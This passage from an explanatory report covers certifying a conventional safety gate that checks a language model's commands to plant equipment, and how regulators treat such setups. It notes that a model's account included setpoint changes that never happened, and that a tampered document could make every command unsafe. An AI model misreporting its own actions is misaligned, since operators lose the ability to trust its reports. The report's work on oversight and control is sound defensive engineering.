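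The report also sorts AI by its use. Level A is AI inside a safety system, level B is AI that helps to develop one, and level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. Level D is AI that engineers have segregated and controlled so that it does not affect the safety function. The report has no adequate set of requirements for class III at levels A to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class.

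A model behind a gate fits the report's example of level C if it makes unsafe proposals, because the example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. To argue for level D, an engineer would have to show that something other than the model limits those proposals.

### Routes around the gate

A proof that the gate's logic is correct doesn't cover bypasses, which tend to appear in plants after certification. For example, a supplier may connect a laptop for remote support, a technician may force an output during a repair, or a software update may give the model a second route to a valve.

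Wiring can address much of this objection. If the gate controls a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) in series with the heater's supply, a command that arrives by another route can't heat the tank unless the gate also allows it. An inspector can trace one power cable more easily than every network connection. The furnace clause also requires the safe state to come from de-energised circuits only, so a broken wire turns the heater off.

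Repairs still require overrides. According to Lundteigen, the operator's duties include monitoring disabled safety functions and taking other measures to compensate for them. On the tank, the simplest compensating measure is to disconnect the model whenever somebody bypasses the gate. Bypasses are harder to rule out on a power grid, which has thousands of breakers and no single cable to trace.

### Hazards that nobody listed

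Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and a language model makes any gaps more dangerous. A hazard study may have dismissed the possibility of draining a heated tank because trained operators don't do it. A model might, so the team needs to repeat the study with the model as a possible cause.

Conventional plants have incomplete lists too. Much of their protection comes from measuring the state of the plant instead of checking commands. A gate for the tank's sixteen commands needs a rule for every dangerous combination, but a trip at 35% needs only one rule. The trip acts whether the cause is OPEN OUTLET, a series of HOLDs, a leak or something nobody foresaw.

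For plants that respond slowly, ISO/IEC likewise prefers a region similar to the recoverable set $R$ over limits based only on the controller's current input. It also warns that simple output limits can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter.

For the tank, the level trip is therefore a better candidate for certification than the gate, which could remain as an uncertified layer in front of it. But a trip needs a measurable warning and enough time to act. If a model adds the wrong ingredient to a chemical batch, there may be no warning until the reaction is out of control. Protection would then have to come from a rule that checks the command, and that rule would need to be certified.

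### Reaching the required SIL

A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the device that acts. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a consultation draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 from the British standards body, includes a note that the standard gives no final SIL to part of a function. Suppose the tank's safety controller has a PFD of 0.00005, its level sensor 0.0008 and its contactor 0.0005. The total is 0.00135, which is SIL 2, even if the controller is certified for SIL 3. To reach SIL 3, the engineer would probably have to add a second sensor and a second contactor.

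The software can be a bigger obstacle. Checking a level against a 35% threshold takes a few function blocks, but a useful gate for a power grid needs a simulator, a database of line ratings and a current estimate of every flow. Verifying all this to SIL 3 would be very difficult, and even a verified program could approve an unsafe action if a line rating were wrong.

One reply is to let complex software outside the safety system search and predict, and have a small certified program check the result, as Lecomte's controller checks a proposed path along the rails. On a grid, protective relays already provide a simple last check by disconnecting a line when its measured current is too high. Where no simple check exists, a simulator may still prevent many accidents, but the operator can't claim a SIL for it.

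Using a second neural network as the gate would bring back the original problem. ISO/IEC allows AI monitors if engineers can justify their independence from the system they monitor. But Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, reports that none of the people he knows working on the third edition see how a deep neural network could meet the standard's software requirements.

### Shared causes of failure

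If the model and the gate rely on the same level gauge, a gauge fault can defeat both. If the gauge sticks at a high reading once in 20 years while the tank drains, the accident rate is one in 20 years, however reliable the gate's logic is. Xia's attacks on a solar grid exploited the same weakness.

If the gate has its own gauge, with a PFD of 0.005, the accident rate falls to one in 4,000 years. But this assumes the gauges fail independently. If 5% of the faults affect both, perhaps because the same deposit builds up on them, those faults alone cause an accident once in 400 years.

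The calculation requires only a low shared fraction, so the gauges don't have to be completely independent. Complete independence may be impossible, because both gauges are in the same tank and the same crew maintains them. Engineers could use a float for one gauge and a pressure sensor for the other. If this cut the shared fraction to 1%, shared faults would cause an accident once in 2,000 years. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common cause failures to its hardware part.

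### When rejection is not enough

On the chemical reactor, rejecting a command can leave the temperature rising, so the certified function has to include the fallback. Its SIL then has to cover the valves, the cooling pump and the stirrer's motor. The pump and the motor need electricity, so the reliability calculation has to include the power supply.

Certifying the checker is not enough if the plant is safe only because the model keeps sending good commands. Lundteigen notes that control functions fall within functional safety when safety depends on their continuous operation. If a reactor stays cool because a language model adjusts the coolant every minute, the model is performing a safety function in continuous mode. The designer must either give that job to a conventional controller or certify the model.

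### Counting the unsafe proposals

A model that sends one command a minute sends 525,600 a year. If 0.1% of them are unsafe, the gate faces about 526 demands a year, roughly a thousand times as many as the tank's conventional controller caused. With $N$ commands a year, an unsafe share $u$ and a probability $p$ that the gate releases an unsafe command, the number released each year is

$$N \cdot u \cdot p = 525{,}600 \times 0.001 \times p$$

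A gate that fails once in 1,000 demands releases 0.53 unsafe commands a year, or about one every two years. To reach the target of one in 10,000 years, the gate's failure probability $p$ must be about $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 2 failures in 10 million demands. The target is much easier to meet with fewer commands or a better model.

| Commands | Unsafe share | Demands a year | Failures allowed |
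|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 0.1% | 526 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| One a minute | 0.001% | 5.3 | 1 in 53,000 |
| One an hour | 0.1% | 8.8 | 1 in 88,000 |
| One an hour | 0.001% | 0.09 | 1 in 880 |

In the last row, the gate works in low-demand mode and needs only SIL 2. In all the other rows it works in high-demand mode, for which the standard uses failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

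The measure is different because hardware can stay broken without anyone noticing. Suppose a gate's hardware fails in this way once in 500 years, and engineers test it every year. A failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the gate is broken one thousandth of the time, which gives a PFD of 0.001. If there is one demand every two years, the yearly test will usually find the fault before the gate has to act. With 526 demands a year, the next unsafe command arrives about 17 hours after the failure, almost always before the next test. Nearly every hidden failure then leads to an accident, so accidents happen about once in 500 years, as often as the hardware fails.

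In high-demand mode, one accident in 10,000 years corresponds to $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, near the strict end of the SIL 3 band. When demands are this frequent, the accident rate from broken hardware hardly depends on their exact number.

Wrong rules, unlike hardware failures, cause errors that are spread over time. If the hardware is perfect but the rules give the wrong answer for one in 1,000 unsafe proposals, the gate releases one unsafe command every two years on average. Doubling the number of unsafe proposals doubles the accidents. The number of demands therefore matters most for systematic faults, which the SIL bands don't measure.

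The 0.1% estimate is also open to challenge because the rate can change overnight. If a tampered document made every command unsafe, the gate would face 1,440 demands in a day, more than it would normally get in two and a half years. Retries after each rejection would add to the total.

A conventional counter can turn the estimate into a limit. For example, it could disconnect the model after 20 rejections in a calendar week and keep it disconnected until the next week starts. The gate would then reject at most about 1,040 commands a year, whatever the model did. This would strengthen the case for level D in the ISO/IEC scheme. The counter would have to be part of the certified system, and it couldn't count unsafe commands that the gate wrongly released. The plant would also need a way to run without the model for the rest of the week.

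### Why testing the model cannot replace the gate

If a model passed enough tests, an operator might want to remove the gate. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, this chance must be at most 5%, so

$$T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

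Showing a rate below one failure per 10 million hours, the upper limit of SIL 3, takes about 30 million hours of testing without a failure. That is around 3,400 years on one plant, or 3.4 years on a thousand identical plants. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. If the supplier changes the model, the old results no longer directly support the claim.

Simulation is much faster. Showing that a model sends fewer than one unsafe command in 10,000 years, at one command a minute, takes about 16 billion test commands. A thousand copies of the model, each producing one command per second, could generate them in half a year.

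Making the tests representative is difficult. ISO/IEC notes that the statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to the data the system receives in use. It also suggests including rare, high-impact events more often than they really occur. But somebody has to think of those events first, because a simulator won't include a mislabelled valve or a misleading maintenance note unless its designers put one there.

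Testing is more useful for estimating how often the model proposes unsafe commands. If none of 3,000 representative commands is unsafe, an engineer can be 95% confident that the unsafe share is below 0.1%. At one command a minute, the test takes about two days. The engineer can use the result to estimate how often a gate must act, but it is millions of times too weak to justify removing the gate.

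The claim for a gate's hardware comes from failure records for many similar parts and an analysis of how the parts work together, since nobody tests a gate for 30 million hours either. The software in a simple gate can be small enough to check completely, which for the tank means checking 192 combinations of command and state. Neither kind of evidence is available for a language model.

For a complex gate, the evidence is weaker. Supporting a claim of 2 failures in 10 million demands would take about 16 million unsafe test proposals. At TwinGridShield's speed, checking them would take less than an hour. But the test needs an independent source of correct answers, and Rafy's experiment took its answers from the same equations that the gate uses.

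### What constrained decoding earns

A decoder can prevent a forbidden command as effectively as a gate can, but it would receive little or no safety credit, the risk reduction that a certifier lets the operator count. Even SIL 1 requires evidence that a function fails on fewer than one demand in ten. A decoder usually runs on a general-purpose server whose operating system, graphics drivers and libraries weren't developed under IEC 61508. It also shares that server with the model, so one fault can affect both. Even if the mask is correct, other software can change the command before it reaches the equipment.

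The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to a protection layer in an ordinary control system to a factor of ten. A decoder would have difficulty qualifying for even that, because it isn't independent of the model whose errors it is meant to stop. Safety-rated hardware would solve only part of the problem, because in BSI's draft a SIL can apply to hardware that runs any class of AI, but the hardware's SIL does not extend to the AI itself.

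The decoder can still reduce the number of demands on the gate. If it prevents 90% of unsafe proposals, the 526 demands a year fall to 53. The engineer should measure this reduction with the mask in operation, because a mask can also push the model toward a permitted command that is unsafe, such as adding water to a nearly full tank.

A cautious design sets the gate's reliability for all 526 demands and treats the decoder's reduction in demands as a margin. If a software update disables the mask, the gate can still handle the extra demands. In normal operation, the decoder means fewer rejections interrupt production.

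### The standards in 2026

An entry in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 that is known as a rule against AI covers only the use of AI to correct faults in safety software. The full entry, which ISO/IEC reproduces, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of techniques for software architecture. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives it more broadly as guidance that AI is "not recommended" above SIL 1. The entry doesn't apply to a language model that sends commands to a separate gate. Even where it does apply, a designer may use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it to the assessor.

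Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. That is close to the practical result for a neural network inside a safety function, but the main obstacles are outside the fault-correction entry, which ISO/IEC lists as under review. The standard requires software to have a correct specification, no built-in design faults, a simple structure and predictable behaviour. Engineers specify a trained network mostly through its data, and they can't review it line by line.

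The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the record for Part 1, lists the edition as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The software part reached the final approval stage in June, according to IEC. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

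The new edition adopts the three classes from TR 5469 under the name "software technology classes". In BSI's draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft doesn't extend this to class III. BSI's draft of the software part mentions classes II and III without stating whether the standard applies to them, though the final text may settle this. The edition also sets levels of independence for the people who carry out safety assurance and, according to IEC's list of changes to Part 7, revises the guidance on "proven in use". An operator who wanted to rely on a model's years of good service would need to read that guidance.

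TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body, the scope of the requirements part includes using a conventional safety function to protect a system that contains AI, which is the arrangement in the argument for certifying only the gate. The series was still in draft this year, and the comment period for the examples part closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Engineers can already develop a gate made of conventional software under the 2010 edition. The new series may be more useful for deciding how to assess the model's effect on the gate.

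IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) is a complete set of the IEC 61511 standards for process plants, published on 30 June 2026. The new date doesn't necessarily mean the requirements have changed. Lundteigen's chapter, which she updated in July, still uses the 2016 edition of Part 1, so a plant owner should check the edition of each part before citing it in a contract.

In the 1980s, many engineers similarly questioned whether programmable logic controllers (PLCs) belonged in safety systems, because software was hard to verify, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. IEC 61508 helped make PLCs acceptable by restricting the programs and how people wrote them. This worked because engineers could read and check the restricted programs. A permitted set restricts a language model's commands, but it doesn't make the model easier to check.

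## What regulators and sector rules require

Even if the gate is certified, national law and sector rules determine whether a company may run a plant with a language model behind it. These rules differ on whether the model must also be certified, how independent the gate must be, and who must approve later changes to the model or the permitted set.

### Advice from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025, gives direct advice on language models in industrial control. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

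The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. In the typical uses they describe, predictive models run close to the equipment, while language models run in the business network and may analyse data exported from the plant.

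The document states that it imposes no requirements, and it doesn't define a safety decision. On the heated tank, which commands count as safety decisions depends on the other equipment. If an independent trip cuts the heater's power at 35%, HEATER 50 is an ordinary operating command, and a bad one interrupts production. Without the trip, almost every command is a safety decision, including HOLD. The advice therefore leaves room for a model to send non-safety commands through a gate, as long as something else protects the plant.

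The guidance also leaves open how often a person must step in. In announcing it, the NSA (2025) recommended a human in the loop for "critical decisions", not for every command. Where AI actively changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person intervenes. On the tank, the model could act alone above 60% and need approval below that.

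The agencies recommend arrangements in which data leaves the control network and the AI system has no persistent access back into it. This fits poorly with a model that sends commands, because those commands need a route into the network. A gate can limit that route to sixteen commands, but attackers can still look for it.

The advice on independence is general. Owners should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. No outside body has to approve a change. Owners test the system away from production first, and can put its recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. A supplier could bypass that procedure with an automatic update, so the agencies' advice on contracts matters. The agencies want vendors to disclose the AI in their products, and operators to control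 when AI features are on.

### When the AI Act covers the model

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is binding, but its strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category does not include chemical plants.

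In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, convenience or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

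Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that improves combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is efficiency. A system that only schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill.

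By the same reasoning, the model's legal status could depend on whether the tank has an independent trip, because without one a bad command can start a fire. A designer who wanted to rely on this argument would need to show that the trip is independent.

For infrastructure, the draft guidelines set further conditions for a system to fall within the category, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its operator must be a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate EU directive.

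| High-risk in the draft guidelines | Not high-risk in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that offers insights on traffic flow but triggers no changes |
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a water network | AI that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| AI that detects anomalies in critical grid functions | AI that forecasts electricity demand, with safety handled separately |

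On a plain reading, a language model that switches traffic lights is high-risk even if a wrapper permits only safe phases, but one that advises staff is not. A model that sets pump speeds for a water utility is harder to classify. The narrow test excludes it because it doesn't protect anything, but the amended definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. The utility would have to point to its independent safety system to show that a failure of the model wouldn't endanger people.

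The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) before the Omnibus became law. The draft acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The gate will often fall outside the AI Act, which doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. A neural network used as the gate would be AI with a safety purpose, so choosing one could make the gate high-risk under the Act.

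### Dates, updates and self-assessment

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to McCann FitzGerald, infrastructure systems already in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design of their systems changes.

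This exemption may not last long for a language model. Suppliers retire old versions, so a plant that uses a cloud-hosted model can't keep the same one indefinitely. Replacing it could well be a significant change, because the new model may output different commands from the same set of sixteen.

For most infrastructure systems, the provider does the assessment itself and needs no outside approval. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. A later change requires a new assessment if the provider did not originally plan for it and it affects compliance or the system's purpose.

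A provider can therefore reduce future work by using its first assessment to describe the changes it expects. For the tank, it might state that engineers may raise the 40% threshold after a documented hazard review, but that adding a seventeenth command requires a new assessment. Raising the threshold only removes permissions, but it still needs review because the plant may need a removed command in an emergency. The provider could also specify the tests that each new model version must pass.

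### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

Factory machines in the European Union will fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, when it replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. If a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system.

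The requirement depends on the function, so using AI alone doesn't trigger it. For example, a language model might start and stop a conveyor to move goods, while a conventional light curtain cuts the power when a worker reaches in. The model performs no safety function, so it needs no outside assessment under this rule. If the model also decided when to stop for the worker, the rule could apply.

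Even then, it's unclear whether "self-evolving" covers language models. The term clearly fits software that continues to learn after installation, but a language model usually stays fixed between updates, so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't evolve by itself. Relying on that argument for a model that protects workers would be risky, since the rule exists because engineers can't fully predict what the software will do.

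Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. A permitted set of commands is useful evidence that a machine will stay within its task, but weaker evidence that it will stay within its movement space, because a permitted command such as "move forward" can take it outside that space.

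The Omnibus moved machinery into the part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly, and required the Commission to write corresponding duties into machinery law. Those duties must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary with the amended text, describes the protection as moved rather than removed. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but that its essential safety requirements apply in full. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

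A factory that connects a language model to a machine it already owns takes on a manufacturer's legal duties for the part it has affected if the change creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new protective measures.

### Rail

Railways have long let a fallible dispatcher request routes from a highly reliable interlocking, so their standards suit a language model whose commands must pass a checker. EN 50126 covers safety management over a system's life, and EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers railway software and replaced separate software standards for signalling and trains.

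The software that requests routes can have a lower grade than the interlocking, but only if the developer shows that the two are independent. Otherwise the whole system takes the higher grade. The developer could reasonably argue for a lower grade if a language model could only request routes. That argument would fail if the model could also reset an axle counter, because it could then falsify the interlocking's inputs.

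Changes to railways in the EU fall under the common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013. The company that proposes a change first decides whether it is significant. The criteria include the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the technology is, and how easily staff can monitor or reverse the change. A language model used for dispatching is new and complex, so a railway would have trouble calling it insignificant.

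For a significant change, the company has to identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in safe use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Comparing the model with a human dispatcher works well for collisions, because the interlocking protects against mistakes by either, but badly for radio messages to drivers, which no interlocking checks. An independent assessment body then reviews the work, and a national or European authority may also have to authorise the equipment.

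Under the method, companies also consider recent smaller changes together. This matters for language models because a railway might install six minor updates and make ten prompt edits, each insignificant on its own, and end up with a system that behaves quite differently from the one it assessed.

### Aircraft and air traffic control

Aviation guidelines give developers less credit for adding a checker. Aircraft developers assign each function a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, one can have level A and the other a lower level, but not below C under the usual guidelines (ED-79 in Europe and ARP4754 in the United States).

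A language model controlling an aircraft from behind a level A gate would still need evidence at level C if an error that the gate failed to reject could destroy the aircraft. Level C software needs requirements that engineers can trace to the code, and they can't trace a requirement such as "never climb into occupied airspace" to particular weights in a language model.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a machine learning guideline that would address this gap. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development. EUROCAE's target for a gap analysis on reinforcement learning is later, June 2027, so the main guideline is unlikely to settle the question for every type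 of learning system.

The *Concept Paper* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is guidance on machine learning. Now in its second issue, it covers levels 1 and 2, where the system assists a person or works alongside one. A language model that instructed aircraft without a human controller would be outside those levels. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as part of its rulemaking.

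An EASA research project investigated the kind of evidence the agency wants: whether training data represent the conditions of use, whether a model's performance carries over to new data, and whether the model is robust. An airline supplier that trains a small network to recognise runways can document its images, but the buyer of a general-purpose language model usually doesn't know what the training data contained.

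An EU air traffic service must notify its authority before changing a system that affects its services, and the authority decides whether to review the safety argument. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, but aviation authorities keep their existing approval powers.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers can rely much more on the checker. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Developers may split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, including by assigning all of ASIL D to one and only ordinary quality management to the other.

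In a car, a language model might propose a speed while a conventional controller limits it according to the distance ahead. If the controller alone can prevent the hazard, the model needs no ASIL for that requirement. The developer still has to analyse shared causes of failure. For example, a camera that feeds both the model and the controller could invalidate the split, as a shared level gauge would on the tank.

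ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training data and safety evidence. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, and later converts it into a standard or withdraws it. Both documents apply only to road vehicles, so neither covers a language model that controls traffic lights.

In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for software updates and to submit any update that affects the type approval to the authority. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. A monthly update to a language model could therefore need the authority's approval in Europe but only the manufacturer's own decision in the United States.

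### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators allow ordinary control systems to have a lower grade than the systems that shut a reactor down. US design criteria require control systems to be separate enough from the protection system that it still meets its reliability, redundancy and independence requirements if a control component fails. A language model could in principle adjust equipment run by the ordinary control systems.

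An independent protection system isn't enough on its own, because the plant's licence is based on an analysis of particular accidents. That analysis might cover, for example, only one feedwater valve failing at a time. A model with access to four valves could close all four, and the protection system might then have to handle an event that nobody had analysed. To prevent this, the permitted set could allow only one valve to move at a time, with a conventional interlock enforcing the limit.

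A US nuclear plant operator can make some changes without prior approval under 10 CFR 50.59. It needs a licence amendment if, among other things, the change could create a new type of accident or more than minimally increase the frequency of a known one. Both are hard to rule out for a language model because its output can vary. In Britain, nuclear operators must have arrangements to classify modifications by their importance to safety, and the regulator can require them to get its agreement before making the more important ones.

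In May 2025, the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations within 18 months, so an operator planning such a change should check the current text.

| Rules | Uncertified model behind a checker | Independence | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Possible for non-safety commands, preferably with a person involved | Other sensors and a way back to conventional control | Plant owner |
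| AI Act, infrastructure | Possible, though the model may still be high-risk | Separate protection can support a lower classification | Provider, by self-assessment |
| Machinery Regulation | Possible if the model has no safety function | Control faults must not create hazards | Manufacturer, and an outside body for self-evolving safety components |
| Rail in the EU | Possible | Developer must prove it, or the whole system takes the higher grade | Company and independent assessor if significant, sometimes an authority |
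| Aircraft | Only with evidence for the model too, if a joint failure would be catastrophic | Independent functions and development | Aviation authority |
| Road vehicles | Possible under ISO 26262 | No shared failure that defeats both elements | Authority in Europe, manufacturer in the US |
| Nuclear in the US | Possible for ordinary control | Protection must survive a control failure | Operator within limits, otherwise the regulator |

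### What an operator can check in the time available

Many of these rules call for human oversight. Under European law, a company that has a person approve each command to compensate for an unreliable model must still meet its other duties. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is involved, and that oversight is itself one of the requirements.

The protection also depends on how much the person can check. Suppose an operator must approve every command on the tank, commands arrive once a minute, and one in 1,000 is unsafe. At 20 seconds each, checking the 480 commands in an eight-hour shift takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, and an unsafe one appears about once in two shifts. If the operator catches 90% of the unsafe commands and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones, only about one rejection in 23 is correct, and the operator would soon learn that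 rejecting a command is usually a mistake.

For a similar reason, CISA and its partners ask owners to compare false alarms with the rate of real problems. They also warn that people who depend on AI can lose manual skills and miss information that the AI has missed. They give no measurements of either effect, so their guidance supports concern about over-reliance, but engineers can't use it to work out how much reliability to subtract.

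The more unsafe commands the gate blocks, the less practice operators get at catching the ones it misses. If one unsafe command gets past the gate every two years, each of five operators sharing the work equally would see one about every ten years. A plant could insert test commands to measure whether operators notice them, as long as the software can't send those commands to the equipment.

The operator may have the same wrong information as the gate, for example if both rely on a stuck level gauge. The model's account can also be false, as in *Narrow and Deep*, where it included setpoint changes that never happened. A useful approval screen would show an independent level reading, the position of each valve and the predicted level in two minutes, none of it written by the model.

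HOLD is also a problem because it looks like a command that needs no thought. At 46%, with the outlet open and the heater on, it leaves 2 minutes and 40 seconds before the heater burns out. If the model has already spent 73 seconds generating the command, the operator has less than a minute and a half to notice the open valve and act. Process engineers commonly assume that a trained response to an alarm reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. They assume this only if the alarm is independent and leaves enough time, and neither condition is met here.

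People are more useful as approvers when they have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. An operator who approves one setpoint an hour makes eight decisions in an eight-hour shift and, at ten minutes each, spends 80 minutes on them. An engineer can also spend a day reviewing a DRAIN procedure before the model is allowed to call it. The permitted set needs similarly careful review, because an error in a single rule can affect thousands of later commands. The person who approves a new rule should therefore have more time, and more authority to refuse, than the operator who approves a command.

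### What an approval covers

An approval that mentions a language model may cover much less than a buyer assumes. A certificate for a safety controller applies only to specific hardware, software versions and conditions of use. A supplier could truthfully advertise a "certified AI control system" when the certificate covers only the gate, not the language model. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that most international AI standards address office IT.

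A buyer should ask the supplier for four details:

- the exact product and version on the certificate
- the safety function and the grade it achieved
- whether the language model is inside or outside the scope
- which changes would make the certificate invalid

For the tank, a sound certificate might cover a level sensor, a safety controller and a contactor that together cut the heater's power at 35%. It would not cover the model's choice of commands, so the plant could replace the model without affecting the certificate. If the certificate instead depended on the model making no more than 20 unsafe proposals a week, the owner would need to test each new version of the model against that limit before connecting it.

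Outsiders can't easily find out which authorities have accepted or refused language-model control systems, because a plant's safety case is usually confidential and, under the AI Act, providers register critical-infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the public part of the EU database. A company that cites another plant as a precedent should obtain a copy of that plant's approval, including its conditions, because a press release could use "approved AI" for either a model that only drafts maintenance notes or one that opens valves.
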